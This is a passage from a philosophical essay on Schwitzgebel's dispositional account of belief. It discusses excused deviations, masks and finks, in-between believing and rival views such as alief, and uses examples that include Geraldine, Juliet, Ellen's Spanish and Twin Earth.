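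The same two conditions cover several of Joe's excuses. If a guest speaks a foreign language, or Joe has fainted, Joe doesn't consider the question. If he is stingy, or knows about the bomb, he has a motivating reason not to answer. The conditions don't excuse his sincere denial, which seems right. They don't excuse him in the Budweiser case either, because he considers the question, has no reason to avoid it and still says no.

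These qualifications work less well if Joe wants to answer but is permanently paralysed. He considers the question and has no reason against answering, but he never answers, so "sufficiently often" doesn't help. Båve's method works because people consider an inference almost immediately before making it, so very little can intervene. Far more can intervene between a guest's thirst and Joe handing him a bottle. Båve contrasts his proposal with the behaviourist idea that to believe something is to be disposed to say it, which seems implausible because so much can inhibit speech, including shyness, dishonesty, defiance and aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage).

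Båve's conditions also leave room for judgement, since somebody has to decide how long is "appropriate" and how often is "sufficiently often". He welcomes this vagueness because he thinks having a concept is itself vague. He even suggests that people might tolerate longer failures with an identifiable cause, such as drugs, which looks very much like an excuse. Still, he has a good reply to critics who list a few exceptions and then add "and so on". He has not found a particularly long list in the literature, and his two conditions cover many of the psychological items on the lists he did find. Schwitzgebel may therefore be too pessimistic about rules for what people think and infer, but Båve gives him little reason to change his mind about rules for how they act.

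### Masks and finks

Philosophers who study dispositions developed their own terms for interference in response to problems with the rule that an object has a disposition if and only if the matching conditional is true of it. Schwitzgebel uses this as a rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls it the simple conditional analysis and describes the standard counterexamples.

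A fragile glass in protective packing wouldn't break if someone struck it, but it still seems to be disposed to break when struck. The packing *masks* the disposition, which means it blocks the process leading from the blow to the breakage without removing the disposition.

A *fink* changes a disposition when the disposition's condition is about to hold. C. B. Martin described a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live in time. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, although at present it isn't disposed to. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis applies the idea to a person and a disc that are disposed so that the disc would cause the person to see yellow if the two came together. In a finkish case, coming together would change the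 person's dispositions, the disc's, or both.

The bomb works like a mask, since it keeps Joe from talking about his beer but leaves his disposition to talk about it intact. Finks are probably common, because a question can change what a person thinks. Suppose Joe has no idea what is in his fridge but always looks when a guest asks. He would answer correctly, although he had no belief on the subject before the guest spoke. Or suppose he believes that there is beer until the question reminds him that he drank the last bottle at lunch. His "no" is then sincere, but it is poor evidence of what he believed before the question.

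Sometimes an object appears to manifest a disposition that it doesn't have. In an example from Lewis, someone who hates styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish on hearing it being struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a gunman who forces Joe to say that there is beer in his fridge makes Joe appear to believe something he doesn't. So an attributor who excuses some failures to manifest a disposition should also discount some apparent manifestations.

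According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen deny that these cases refute the simple analysis, because they deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. On this view, Joe would similarly be disposed to mention his beer only when speaking is safe, not while the bomb is there. *Teleological Dispositions* replies that if Choi is right, it is hard to see why so many people have had the opposite intuition.

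Schwitzgebel doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Joe is excused on either view. He allows that a disposition may have a very long list of tacit conditions, in which case one of them failed to hold when Joe kept quiet. He also allows that a disposition may have few conditions and sometimes fail to manifest even when they all hold. He prefers to keep dispositions "relatively simple and folksy".

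The dispute matters more for excuses that come from inside the person. Joe's stinginess is part of him, whereas the bomb is outside him and the packing is outside the glass. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield adapts a suggestion of Choi's and argues that no disposition is susceptible to finks intrinsic to its bearer. If the same were true of masks, a lifelong miser would lack the disposition to offer people beer, rather than having it masked by his stinginess.

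Not offering beer to guests need not count against a person's belief that he has some. Schwitzgebel's 2012 paper says that a person might excusably *lack* some of the dispositions in a stereotype. He may have a single broad disposition to act as someone with beer would act, with an exception for guests, or he may have a cluster of narrower dispositions that doesn't include offering beer to guests. Schwitzgebel sees no principled difference between these descriptions.

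### Would enough excuses save any attribution?

If no rule limits excuses, a determined attributor could apparently defend any claim about what someone believes. He could insist that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge, and say that Joe denies it as part of a secret plan, doesn't look because he isn't thirsty, and only pretends to be surprised when he finds a bottle. Each excuse is possible, and with enough of them no evidence would count against the attribution.

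The main reply is that an excuse has testable consequences. As Schwitzgebel notes, if the gunman walked away or the guest started speaking English, Joe would again generally conform to the stereotype. Anyone who offers one of these excuses is committed to that prediction. If the gunman leaves and Joe still sincerely says that he has no beer, fear was not the whole explanation.

An excuse must also do more than explain a deviation. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, distinguishes excuses, which suggest that the person still has the disposition, from explanations of why she no longer has it. Someone planning your surprise party won't say how well the plans are going while you are in earshot. Your presence excuses her silence, because she would say so if you left. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may be different. The vow at first kept him from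 acting on his disposition to say what he believes, but by now it may have destroyed the disposition. If so, the vow explains why he lacks the disposition and does not excuse his silence.

Tumulty applies the distinction to an argument by Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie. They had used Schwitzgebel's account to argue that people with delusions believe them, and that their unusual circumstances explain why they don't act and think as believers would. For example, Bayne and Pacherie point out that people with delusions know that doctors are likely to commit them to a psychiatric hospital if they act on their delusions. Tumulty accepts this as an excuse and imagines a man with the Capgras delusion who doesn't press the police to look for his missing wife because he fears the hospital. But a loving husband who really believed that someone had kidnapped his wife would normally accept a stay in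 hospital to save her. The man's fear therefore excuses him only if he has some further belief, for example that he could not search for her himself if the doctors locked him up.

Bayne and Pacherie also mention disrupted motivation, which is harder to assess. An engine without fuel keeps all its dispositions and runs again once refuelled. If a patient's lack of motivation is like that, it excuses him. But Tumulty cites research on schizophrenia, which often involves delusions, showing that people with the condition sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble representing a benefit as important or keeping it in working memory. A husband with this difficulty might fail to call the police because he does not steadily think of his wife as missing. If so, he lacks some of the thoughts that go with the belief, as well as some of the actions, and his lack of motivation does not excuse him.

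Excuses do not automatically rescue an attribution, and people can investigate whether a particular excuse is genuine. But the line between an excuse and an explanation is less firm than Tumulty needs, because Schwitzgebel says a person may excusably lack a disposition. On that view, the silent man might still be excused. He doesn't speak, but he may write, nod, draw conclusions and feel surprised as other believers do, which would give others good reason to say what he believes.

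The objection is strongest when every expected manifestation is missing and each absence has its own excuse. An excuse removes a reason to deny the belief without giving a reason to attribute it. A guest who learns about the bomb understands why Joe is silent, but still doesn't know whether there is beer in the fridge or whether Joe thinks there is. An attributor who has only excuses has no evidence that the person matches the stereotype.

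### Excuses that mention other beliefs

Most of Joe's excuses involve other attitudes, such as wanting to keep his beer or believing that speaking will set off the bomb. This brings back Chisholm's objection about Geronimo and his aunt. If the proviso on every disposition includes further beliefs and desires, the account seems to explain belief in terms of belief.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, tried to solve Chisholm's problem. According to Schwitzgebel, D. M. Armstrong and Sydney Shoemaker considered a mental state's typical causes as well as its effects, and they hoped to define all mental states together in nonmental terms. Such a definition of Joe's belief about the beer would include what typically produces it, such as seeing bottles in the fridge, as well as what it leads him to do. Schwitzgebel isn't trying to eliminate mental terms, so he sees no need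 for this and can simply mention Joe's desire to keep his beer.

In practice, an attributor can still reason in a circle. Suppose the only sign that Joe is stingy is that he offered the guest no beer. The attributor infers that Joe is stingy by assuming he knows about the beer, then uses the stinginess to defend that assumption. To avoid this, the attributor needs separate evidence of stinginess, for example that Joe also hides the crisps and never buys a round. An excuse is therefore only as good as the evidence for the attitudes it mentions, though this doesn't make the account itself circular.

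### Super-spartans and weather watchers

Two thought experiments describe extreme cases of excused deviation. Putnam (1963) imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain but suppress almost all the behaviour that normally goes with it. He meant them as an objection to behaviourism, because they are in pain without showing it. Galen Strawson (1994) imagined "weather watchers", creatures with beliefs and desires about the weather who are constitutionally incapable of acting on them.

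Schwitzgebel replies that the super-spartans and the weather watchers still have the experiences and thoughts that go with their mental states, and that without these there would be no reason to regard them as believers. Both groups also have familiar excuses for their lack of behaviour. The super-spartans have contrary interests, as stingy Joe does, and the weather watchers are incapable of acting, like someone who is paralysed.

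The reply works well for the super-spartans. Putnam's example concerns pain, but we can easily imagine people who hide a belief just as thoroughly. Their self-control masks their dispositions, much as packing masks the fragility of a glass. If every glass in a country were in packing, that would not show that glass there isn't fragile.

The weather watchers are less like Joe, whose behaviour returns when he comes round from a blackout or someone defuses the bomb. Nothing in the weather watchers' lives would allow them to act, so it is doubtful that they have behavioural dispositions for their incapacity to block. By Tumulty's test, the incapacity explains why they lack these dispositions but doesn't excuse the lack. Schwitzgebel could answer that the lack is excusable, or he could treat the weather watchers as he treats dogs. (Language models raise a similar choice.) He suggests that when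 people say a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, they may be disregarding the part of the stereotype that involves speech. An attributor could likewise disregard the behavioural part for the weather watchers and ask whether they match the rest. A weather watcher who expects rain, pictures it and feels disappointed when the sky clears would match it well, although nobody watching from outside could tell.

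## When deviations are not excused and the case is mixed

Sometimes an attributor finds no excuse for a person's deviations but still can't say that the person lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend whose daughter uses drugs, Geraldine deplores the friend's parenting and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries about Adam's behaviour, she sincerely defends her son. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when Adam slouches home late at night with bloodshot eyes, and when she accuses him of smoking, she sees through his denials. In a certain mood she would tell her therapist that she thinks he smokes, though in another she would sincerely take it back.

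Geraldine isn't lying to her friend, and nobody is forcing her to speak. Her denials also affect whom she criticises and how she answers her husband, so they aren't an isolated lapse. But her suspicions are just as real. Schwitzgebel says that she is *in between*, meaning that it is not quite right to say either that she believes Adam smokes marijuana or that she doesn't. He had argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that such states are common. The term describes how well Geraldine fits the stereotype, not a third attitude alongside belief and disbelief.

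Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that the limits on excuses give a general reason to expect cases like hers. Since attributors can't excuse every deviation, some people will have part of the expected pattern and lack the rest without an excuse. People can lack different parts of it, and to different extents. No sharp line seems to separate believers from everyone else, which makes "believes" a vague word like "tall".

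### Why more knowledge would not settle the matter

Schwitzgebel claims that someone could know everything there is to know about Geraldine and still be unable to classify her. Attributors often hesitate because they know too little about someone, but he explicitly denies that this is the trouble in her case. He is not inferring that there is no fact about what she really believes from our inability to find it out.

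Suppose an attributor did know everything. He could predict what she would say at lunch, what she would feel at two in the morning, and which mood would lead her to admit it in her therapist's office. Now suppose he wants to know what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. Her dispositions are still mixed. More research might explain why (perhaps she is ashamed) or show whether they are likely to change. But the attributor already knows the whole pattern, and neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" describes it well.

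The same thing happens with less contentious words, such as "stable". Schwitzgebel gives the example of a computer that is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after a print job. An owner who knows exactly when it crashes would not wonder whether it is really stable. A representationalist, however, would still ask whether Geraldine has stored the claim that Adam smokes.

### Why she is not 60 per cent sure

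Another way to describe Geraldine would be to assign her a degree of confidence. Philosophers and statisticians often represent confidence as a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and Geraldine's might be 0.6.

That number would suit someone mildly inclined to expect a particular candidate to win an election. She would hedge if asked, she would bet only at decent odds, and neither result would surprise her much. Geraldine, by contrast, is confident at lunch that Adam doesn't smoke, and confident that he does when he comes home with bloodshot eyes. An attributor who assigned her 0.6 would wrongly expect her to be hesitant on both occasions.

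Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, objects that feelings are a poor guide to confidence. His target is Antonio, an example from the 2001 paper, who feels certain that God is involved when a child is born but finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house. Rowbottom cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's point that people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. A surge of feeling in church may therefore be weak evidence of how firmly Antonio believes in God. This is a fair point about Antonio, but it has less force against Geraldine, because she also acts differently in different situations, accusing Adam at night and defending him to his father.

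Rowbottom's better objection is that a person's confidence can depend on her situation. A single number can't describe Geraldine's confidence, but a different number for each situation might.

### Patterns an observer can recognise

An attributor who can't say simply whether a person believes something can often still say what kind of mixture of dispositions the person has. Schwitzgebel lists eight common patterns but doesn't claim the list is complete. Recognising one of these patterns lets the attributor make some of the predictions that a simple attribution would have allowed.

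**Practical know-how.** A driver turns into her driveway at the right moment and by the right amount every day, but she couldn't tell anyone when to turn or how far. She fits the stereotype in a narrow area of practical skill and deviates from it nearly everywhere else, especially in speech. An observer can expect her to make the turn smoothly but give poor instructions to anyone else who tries it.

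**Beliefs still forming.** Learners often pass through a stage in which they succeed only with help. Schwitzgebel takes this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children typically acquire major new abilities by first exercising them with prompts or in a suitably arranged setting. At this stage a child answers correctly when an adult breaks the problem into steps but fails when left alone, and she needs less help over time. In *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, Schwitzgebel (1999) complained that researchers had largely ignored this stage when studying two milestones: understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

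**Partial forgetting.** This is roughly the same process in reverse. When Schwitzgebel left Berkeley, he could easily recite his old telephone number. Later it took effort, and by the time he wrote the paper he needed a prompt. He expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it out from a list, and then not even that. An observer can predict that he will do better with more prompting. His confidence doesn't decline smoothly, since with the right prompt he may be quite sure of a number he couldn't recall a minute before.

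Rowbottom makes two criticisms of a similar example, in which an old man has forgotten the surname of someone who lived across the hall from him at university. The first is that a memory might become inaccessible in a single moment, with no in-between period. This may happen, but it doesn't fit the telephone number, which remained accessible in some conditions but not others. The second is that even a student who lives across the hall would forget the name if he were blind drunk, which seems to make every belief an in-between one. But drunkenness is an excuse, because the student's failure ends when he sobers up, whereas the old man's doesn't.

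A person can deviate from a stereotype because she doesn't know a related fact, as Joe does if he has never learned that Budweiser is a beer. In the best-known example, from Saul Kripke, Pierre grows up in France and accepts, in French, that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and says in English that London is ugly. He doesn't realise that the two names refer to one city, so he would sincerely deny in French what he sincerely says in English. Schwitzgebel suggests that Pierre is in between believing and not believing that London is ugly, and that we can intuitively work out fairly well how his ignorance will affect him. We can predict that he would recommend a holiday in "Londres" to a French cousin while complaining to his neighbours about the view. Reflection wouldn't help him, because he lacks the information that Londres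 is London.

Some mixed cases involve low confidence, which a number can describe. If Joe is only about 0.75 confident that there is beer in the fridge, he may say "let me check" to a guest instead of offering a beer. He will hedge, he may refuse to commit if there is a penalty for being wrong, and he will be less surprised by an empty shelf. But we can't tell from the number whether he believes there is beer. Some people would count anything above 0.5 as belief. Schwitzgebel finds this as artificial as calling a colour yellow because it is 55 per cent yellow, 25 per cent blue and 20 per cent red.

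**Unreflective inconsistency.** Roshini, in the 2001 paper, teaches ten-year-olds that a positive integer is prime if nothing divides it evenly except 1 and the number itself. That definition includes 1, which she knows is not prime. She will endorse the definition until something reminds her of the exception, and will then correct it at once. (Similarly, Ellen would agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, although she uses some exceptions correctly.) Rowbottom thinks it is enough to say that Roshini has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people do, and he cites Russell's paradox, the contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in early set theory. This is a reasonable description of Roshini, but it leaves out how easily she would correct her mistake. A pupil who asked "what about 1?" would put her right in seconds, whereas the contradiction in set theory was hard to find.

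**Unconscious belief and self-deception.** In some clinical cases, a patient says something under hypnosis or in free association and has symptoms that seem to fit it, but normally won't assent to it even in private, because the thought is unpleasant. Schwitzgebel leaves open how often this happens. An observer can expect the patient to show signs of the belief indirectly but deny it when asked. Self-deception may be a special case of this pattern. Geraldine fits it imperfectly, since she would sometimes admit without hesitation that Adam smokes. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether self-deceived people believe what they say, the opposite, or both. Few have said, as Schwitzgebel does, that it isn't quite right to attribute either belief to them.

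The patterns differ in how irrational they make a person seem. Roughly, people seem more irrational if a little reflection would correct the deviation, so Roshini seems more at fault than Pierre. The closer someone comes to a familiar pattern, the less puzzling we find her. Schwitzgebel says that if a person's dispositions on a subject varied widely and followed no pattern, in the extreme we would have to call it insanity.

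### When conduct contradicts sincere profession

Ana is harder to classify. She sincerely judges that the footbridge is safe, but much of what she does suggests otherwise. She doesn't seem to be avoiding an unpleasant thought, and she hasn't forgotten anything. The 2010 paper is about people like her. It also contains the original versions of the Juliet and Ben cases, which the passers-by in Madison read in altered form.

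The original Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has critically examined the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it vehemently. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when a white or Asian student does, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. This affects her marking and how she leads discussions. She may know this about herself and try to overcome it.

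The original Ben read the email about the bridge closure and realised at once that he would need another route, yet he still drives towards the bridge two days running. He also forgets to leave home earlier, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route passes the cleaners.

Schwitzgebel places both of them in between believing and not believing. Juliet judges and argues as an egalitarian would, and blatant racism shocks her, but many of her feelings and most of her spontaneous judgements about individuals don't fit that pattern. Other philosophers have given more definite answers, each with some advantage over his.

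### She believes what she judges

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people in Juliet's position simply believe what they sincerely judge. They assign belief to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument, and they attribute the contrary reactions to something else.

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, calls this other thing *alief*. An alief is a mental state in which a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act come to mind together by association. Her main example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, thousands of feet above the ground. Visitors who walk out on it believe that it will hold them, since otherwise they would stay off. But they also have an alief, made up of the sight of the drop, fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler uses alief to explain, too, why volunteers in an experiment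 by the psychologist Paul Rozin were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle that they had themselves labeled "sodium cyanide".

Gendler argues that doubt and forgetfulness can't explain such reactions. She once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet in another city, and then rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in, while telling her friend that she didn't have the wallet. She wasn't hoping that it might be there after all. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, replies that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of her cases. If so, there is less need for a new kind of mental state.

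Gendler and Schwitzgebel agree that someone who trembles on the Skywalk's glass floor still believes it is solid, and Gendler says in a note that her cases are not Schwitzgebel's in-between beliefs. The trembling is a narrow deviation and arguably an excused one, because the person draws few conclusions from it. But Juliet does draw conclusions, such as that one applicant is less able than another or that an essay deserves a lower mark.

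Schwitzgebel's main objection is that nobody can separate the thoughtful part of the mind from the automatic part as neatly as this view requires. Habits often respond to evidence. When he starts using a different car park, he soon sets off in the right direction after work, sometimes without thinking. Sincere judgements can also resist evidence. Juliet's opinion about equality is tied to her politics, and he suspects she would be slow to give it up if the evidence changed. Both claims are plausible, although the second relies on a guess about an imaginary person. They show only that the division is a matter of degree, and Gendler could accept that most habits respond to evidence more slowly than most judgements do.

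Zimmerman also argues from the way people criticise each other. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant or to use arguments to convince him that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel grants this but points out that other criticisms fit. Ben can call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open, and Juliet's colleagues can praise her grasp of the research but not her deep egalitarian convictions.

Albahari's *Alief or belief?* (2013) gives the best defence of the view. Suppose two visitors on the Skywalk both sincerely judge that it is safe. One has no fear of heights, but the other, Fiona, is having a violent phobic reaction. We can predict what the first will say, infer and bet about the walkway, and the obvious explanation is that he believes it is safe. We can predict the same things about Fiona, so it seems inconsistent to deny her the belief. Albahari concludes that sincere judgement is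 enough for belief, as long as it belongs to a wider tendency to reason and bet accordingly.

The argument is persuasive about Fiona, although anyone who treats a phobia as an excuse can reach the same verdict without it. It works less well for Juliet, because the predictions start to fail. She would bet that the races are equally intelligent, but if asked on the first day of term which students would get the highest marks, she would probably bet against the black students and make similar inferences about them.

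### She believes what she enacts

David Hunter takes the opposite view, that people like Juliet believe what their conduct reflects but are *alienated* from that belief, like a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view. If he had to attribute one belief to Juliet, he would choose the racist one, because it better captures her everyday behaviour.

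Schwitzgebel's first doubt about the view is that it sounds odd. Nobody says "I believe that death is bad, but I regard that belief as false." Hunter could reply that a sentence can be odd to say and still be true. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is odd in the same way, but it describes a possible situation. Schwitzgebel accepts that the oddity is not decisive and that his own view also leads to some unnatural ways of speaking.

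A more serious difficulty is that rejecting a claim itself departs from the stereotype for believing it. Someone who believes that one race is less intelligent will normally say so to herself, argue from it and resist evidence against it, and Juliet does none of these things. Schwitzgebel infers that an alienated belief is always an in-between one. Hunter treats alienation and in-between belief as separate matters, so that a person could fully believe something she repudiates. It is hard to see how she could if sincere judgement is central to the stereotype, as most participants in the studies of Don seemed to think.

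### She believes both, or her belief shifts

Brie Gertler appears to hold that Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless we also say in which respects she thinks and acts as an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. Once we have said that, he argues, adding that she believes both tells us nothing more. His own account also rules it out, since nobody could closely match two stereotypes that call for opposite judgements and conduct. He admits that this argument comes close to assuming what he needs to prove.

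Albahari offers a way to make sense of the idea. If either sincere judgement or a suitable pattern of action and feeling is enough for belief, a person can meet one standard for believing a claim and the other for believing its opposite. Fiona would then have contradictory beliefs about the walkway. A visitor who merely hesitates before stepping onto it would believe that it is safe and have only an alief that it isn't. Albahari thinks philosophers are wrong to impose one verdict on every case of this kind. That criticism applies to the 2010 paper, which for simplicity treats each rival view as if it were meant to cover all the paper's examples. But it doesn't count against in-between verdicts in general, because Albahari allows that some cases may deserve one.

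The remaining possibility is that Juliet's belief changes with her situation. Schwitzgebel objects that this view doesn't seem to determine what she believes when she is mowing the lawn and thinking about nothing in particular. He also objects that she can apparently have a racist reaction while sincerely judging that the races are equal, for example when she undervalues a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

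In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom answers both. Juliet's confidence may stay the same while she mows, washes up and sleeps, and change only when she meets or imagines someone who isn't white. As for the essay, she may be wrong about how confident she is at that moment, or her confidence may fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice.

He illustrates the idea with Kaipeng, another character from the 2010 paper. Kaipeng is a Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad and then trembles on the battlefield. Rowbottom writes D(p|r) for a person's degree of belief in p on the assumption that r is true. Let p be "death is bad" and r be "death is imminent". Kaipeng might have

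- D(p|r) = 0.9
- D(p|not-r) = 0.1

In the barracks he assumes that death is not imminent, so the lower figure is active and he argues like a Stoic. On the battlefield he concludes that death is imminent, so the higher figure becomes active and he trembles. Confidence can also change without the person learning anything new. Antonio may believe in God when he is full of wonder, be undecided when he is calm and disbelieve when he is irritated. If we want a single answer about whether Antonio believes, Rowbottom suggests the one that holds when Antonio is calm.

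This is the strongest of the rival views, partly because Rowbottom claims only that some real cases may work this way. It also meets the complaint that 0.6 misdescribes Geraldine, whose confidence that Adam smokes could be 0.1 at lunch and 0.9 at two in the morning. But this brings the view close to the one it opposes. Rowbottom describes D(p|r) as the degree of belief someone is disposed to have when she assumes r, so a list of such figures partly describes her dispositional profile. The two philosophers still disagree about whether she has one definite degree of belief at each moment, including when she is mowing the lawn.

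Something like the shifting view may even be right for Ben. Schwitzgebel suggests that when Ben reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly match the belief that the bridge is closed, so that he fully believes it, and that they then become mixed. Juliet's two sets of dispositions, by contrast, seem to operate at the same time.

### Why people expect others to fit

People rarely describe someone like Geraldine with detachment. They feel that something is wrong with her and want to know what she *really* thinks. According to Schwitzgebel, this is because stereotypes of belief express both what usually happens and how we think people ought to think, feel and behave.

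We don't excuse Geraldine's and Roshini's deviations, partly because we expect that good reasoning would remove them. If Geraldine put together Adam's bloodshot eyes, late nights and feeble denials, she would stop telling her friend that he has no problem. Conversely, someone who reasons badly will generally fail to fit the stereotypes.

But reason doesn't require everything in a stereotype. Suppose a man has been counting on a job offer, learns that it isn't coming, and feels no disappointment. He has made no mistake in reasoning, yet his reaction makes people uneasy. The same goes for Ana if she feels no surprise when the council closes the bridge. According to Schwitzgebel, we feel this unease because we constantly rely on stereotypes to work out what to expect from each other, so we hold each other to them even where logic doesn't require it.

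The pressure is easier to see with desires, because reason constrains them less. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others, even when she isn't grieving or already full of sweets. She isn't being illogical, but we still want to know whether she really likes it. We soon let the matter drop when it's only ice cream, but we are less tolerant when more is at stake or when the deviation affects more of a person's life. We also tolerate familiar deviations, which is why nobody reproaches a driver who can't explain how she steers into her driveway.

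Schwitzgebel follows several philosophers, including Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, in treating sincere statements of belief partly as commitments, which put pressure on the speaker to live up to them. When a colleague tells him that the department has a new chair, his dispositions change almost at once, and he starts putting forms in a different pigeonhole. But someone who concludes that her marriage is worth preserving, or that her students deserve her respect, has to work at changing her dispositions. Schwitzgebel says that he sincerely judges family to be more important than work, yet that he leaves home early, returns late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family matters more, he answers "kind of". She is asking for more than an accurate description, since he could make the answer "yes" by coming home earlier.

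## How the attributor's interests decide borderline cases

A wife who asks whether her husband really believes that family matters more than work may want to know whether he will start coming home earlier. A radio producer might ask the same question because she needs someone to defend family life in a debate. If he defends family life sincerely and well but rarely sees his own family, "yes" would be a good enough answer for the producer but would mislead his wife.

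On Schwitzgebel's account, when nothing fully excuses a deviation, its importance generally depends on the context of attribution, meaning the attributor's situation and purposes. A missing disposition matters much more to an attributor who needs to rely on it.

He gives the example of a child studying for a test. She reads and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. Does she believe that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620?

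She fits much of the stereotype. She will write "1620" on the test, and a book that gave the date as 1650 would probably surprise her. But she won't conclude that Europeans landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and when she imagines the landing she may picture the wrong people. Like Joe, who doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer, she goes wrong because she doesn't know a related fact, and that only partly excuses her.

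A parent who wants to know how the child will do in a quiz on dates can say that the child believes it, because the dispositions the child lacks won't affect the score. A teacher who wants to know whether the child is ready for a lesson on European settlement should not say so, because the lesson depends on a conclusion the child can't yet draw. The child's state of mind is the same in both cases. Schwitzgebel's claim here is about how best to describe that state, and whether the belief itself could vary with context is a further question.

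Purpose makes this difference because people use an attribution to infer the rest of the pattern. In Ryle's terms, "she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620" is an inference-ticket. The parent will use it only to infer the child's written answer to a question about the date, and that inference is sound, but the teacher would use it to infer dispositions the child lacks.

### Ellen's Spanish

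Ellen's inconsistency is unreflective. She studied Spanish for four years in high school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. She has met many that are, such as *mesa* (table), *niña* (girl), *oreja* (ear) and *vaca* (cow). She has occasionally met nouns ending in "ista", such as *anarquista* (anarchist) and *bolchevista* (Bolshevik), which are masculine when they refer to a man, and she uses them correctly. She would stop agreeing with the rule if one of these came to mind as a counterexample, but usually none does.

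Schwitzgebel finds it acceptable to say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but this seems wrong if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing gender mistakes when she speaks. Someone who applied the rule in conversation would call a male anarchist *una anarquista*, but Ellen wouldn't.

An invented numerical example, not from Schwitzgebel's paper, shows how this works. It uses four dispositions that we would expect in someone who believed the rule. The attributor weights each one by how much it matters for her purpose, and the weights add up to 1. Ellen's match with the stereotype is the sum of the weights of the dispositions she has.

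| Disposition | Ellen's score | Weight for predicting a debate | Weight for predicting her speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reasons from the rule | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Misuses the exceptions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Affirms the rule when reminded of the exceptions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Match** | | **0.8** | **0.2** |

The match is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the debate and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for her speech. Ellen's scores are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ.

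Whatever the weights, someone with all four dispositions would match the stereotype perfectly and someone with none would score 0, which fits Schwitzgebel's matching rule. Weights affect the score only in mixed cases, where they can change it greatly. An attributor who cared only whether Ellen affirms the rule would give her a perfect match, and one who cared only whether she misuses the exceptions would give her 0.

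The situation limits which weights are reasonable. If Ellen's opponent in the debate speaks fluent Spanish and is sure to mention *anarquista*, Ellen's reaction to a reminder matters much more. With weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, her match falls to 0.4, and nobody should count on her to keep defending the rule.

Schwitzgebel gives no weights for the dispositions and no threshold above which a match counts as belief. Real dispositions also come in degrees and overlap, so dividing up the list differently could change the total. The arithmetic can show which way an attributor's purpose shifts the verdict, but nobody could use it to work out what Ellen believes.

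### Water on two planets

An attributor's purpose can also affect what we take a belief to be about. In Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain "twater", which has a different chemical composition from water. The inhabitants of both planets have no way to tell the two liquids apart. Wayne lives on Earth and Dwayne on Twin Earth, and they are identical molecule for molecule, apart from the water and twater in their bodies. Both say "water is clear and potable". It seems natural to say that Wayne's belief is about water and Dwayne's is about twater. Externalists conclude that what a person believes depends partly on the world outside him.

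This looks like a problem for a dispositional account, because two identical men should have identical dispositions and therefore the same beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that we can define some dispositions partly by a person's past or surroundings. Only Wayne is disposed to regard the water in front of him as the same kind of stuff that Wayne drank as a child. Only Dwayne is disposed to use the word "water" for whatever people on Twin Earth call by that name. So the men share most but not all of their dispositions, and an attributor has to decide whether the differences matter.

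Schwitzgebel then imagines that both men are environmental engineers working on a large water-treatment project, and that a miracle teleports each to the other's planet. Wayne's co-workers worry about whether Dwayne can carry on with the project. It seems right to reassure them that Dwayne's opinions about water treatment are exactly the same as Wayne's. The co-workers want to know how he will do the job, and the two men share the dispositions that affect this. A chemist on Earth who wanted to know what flows in Twin Earth's rivers would have a different interest. If Dwayne told her they were full of water, she would be wrong to take him to believe what Wayne would believe if he said the same thing.

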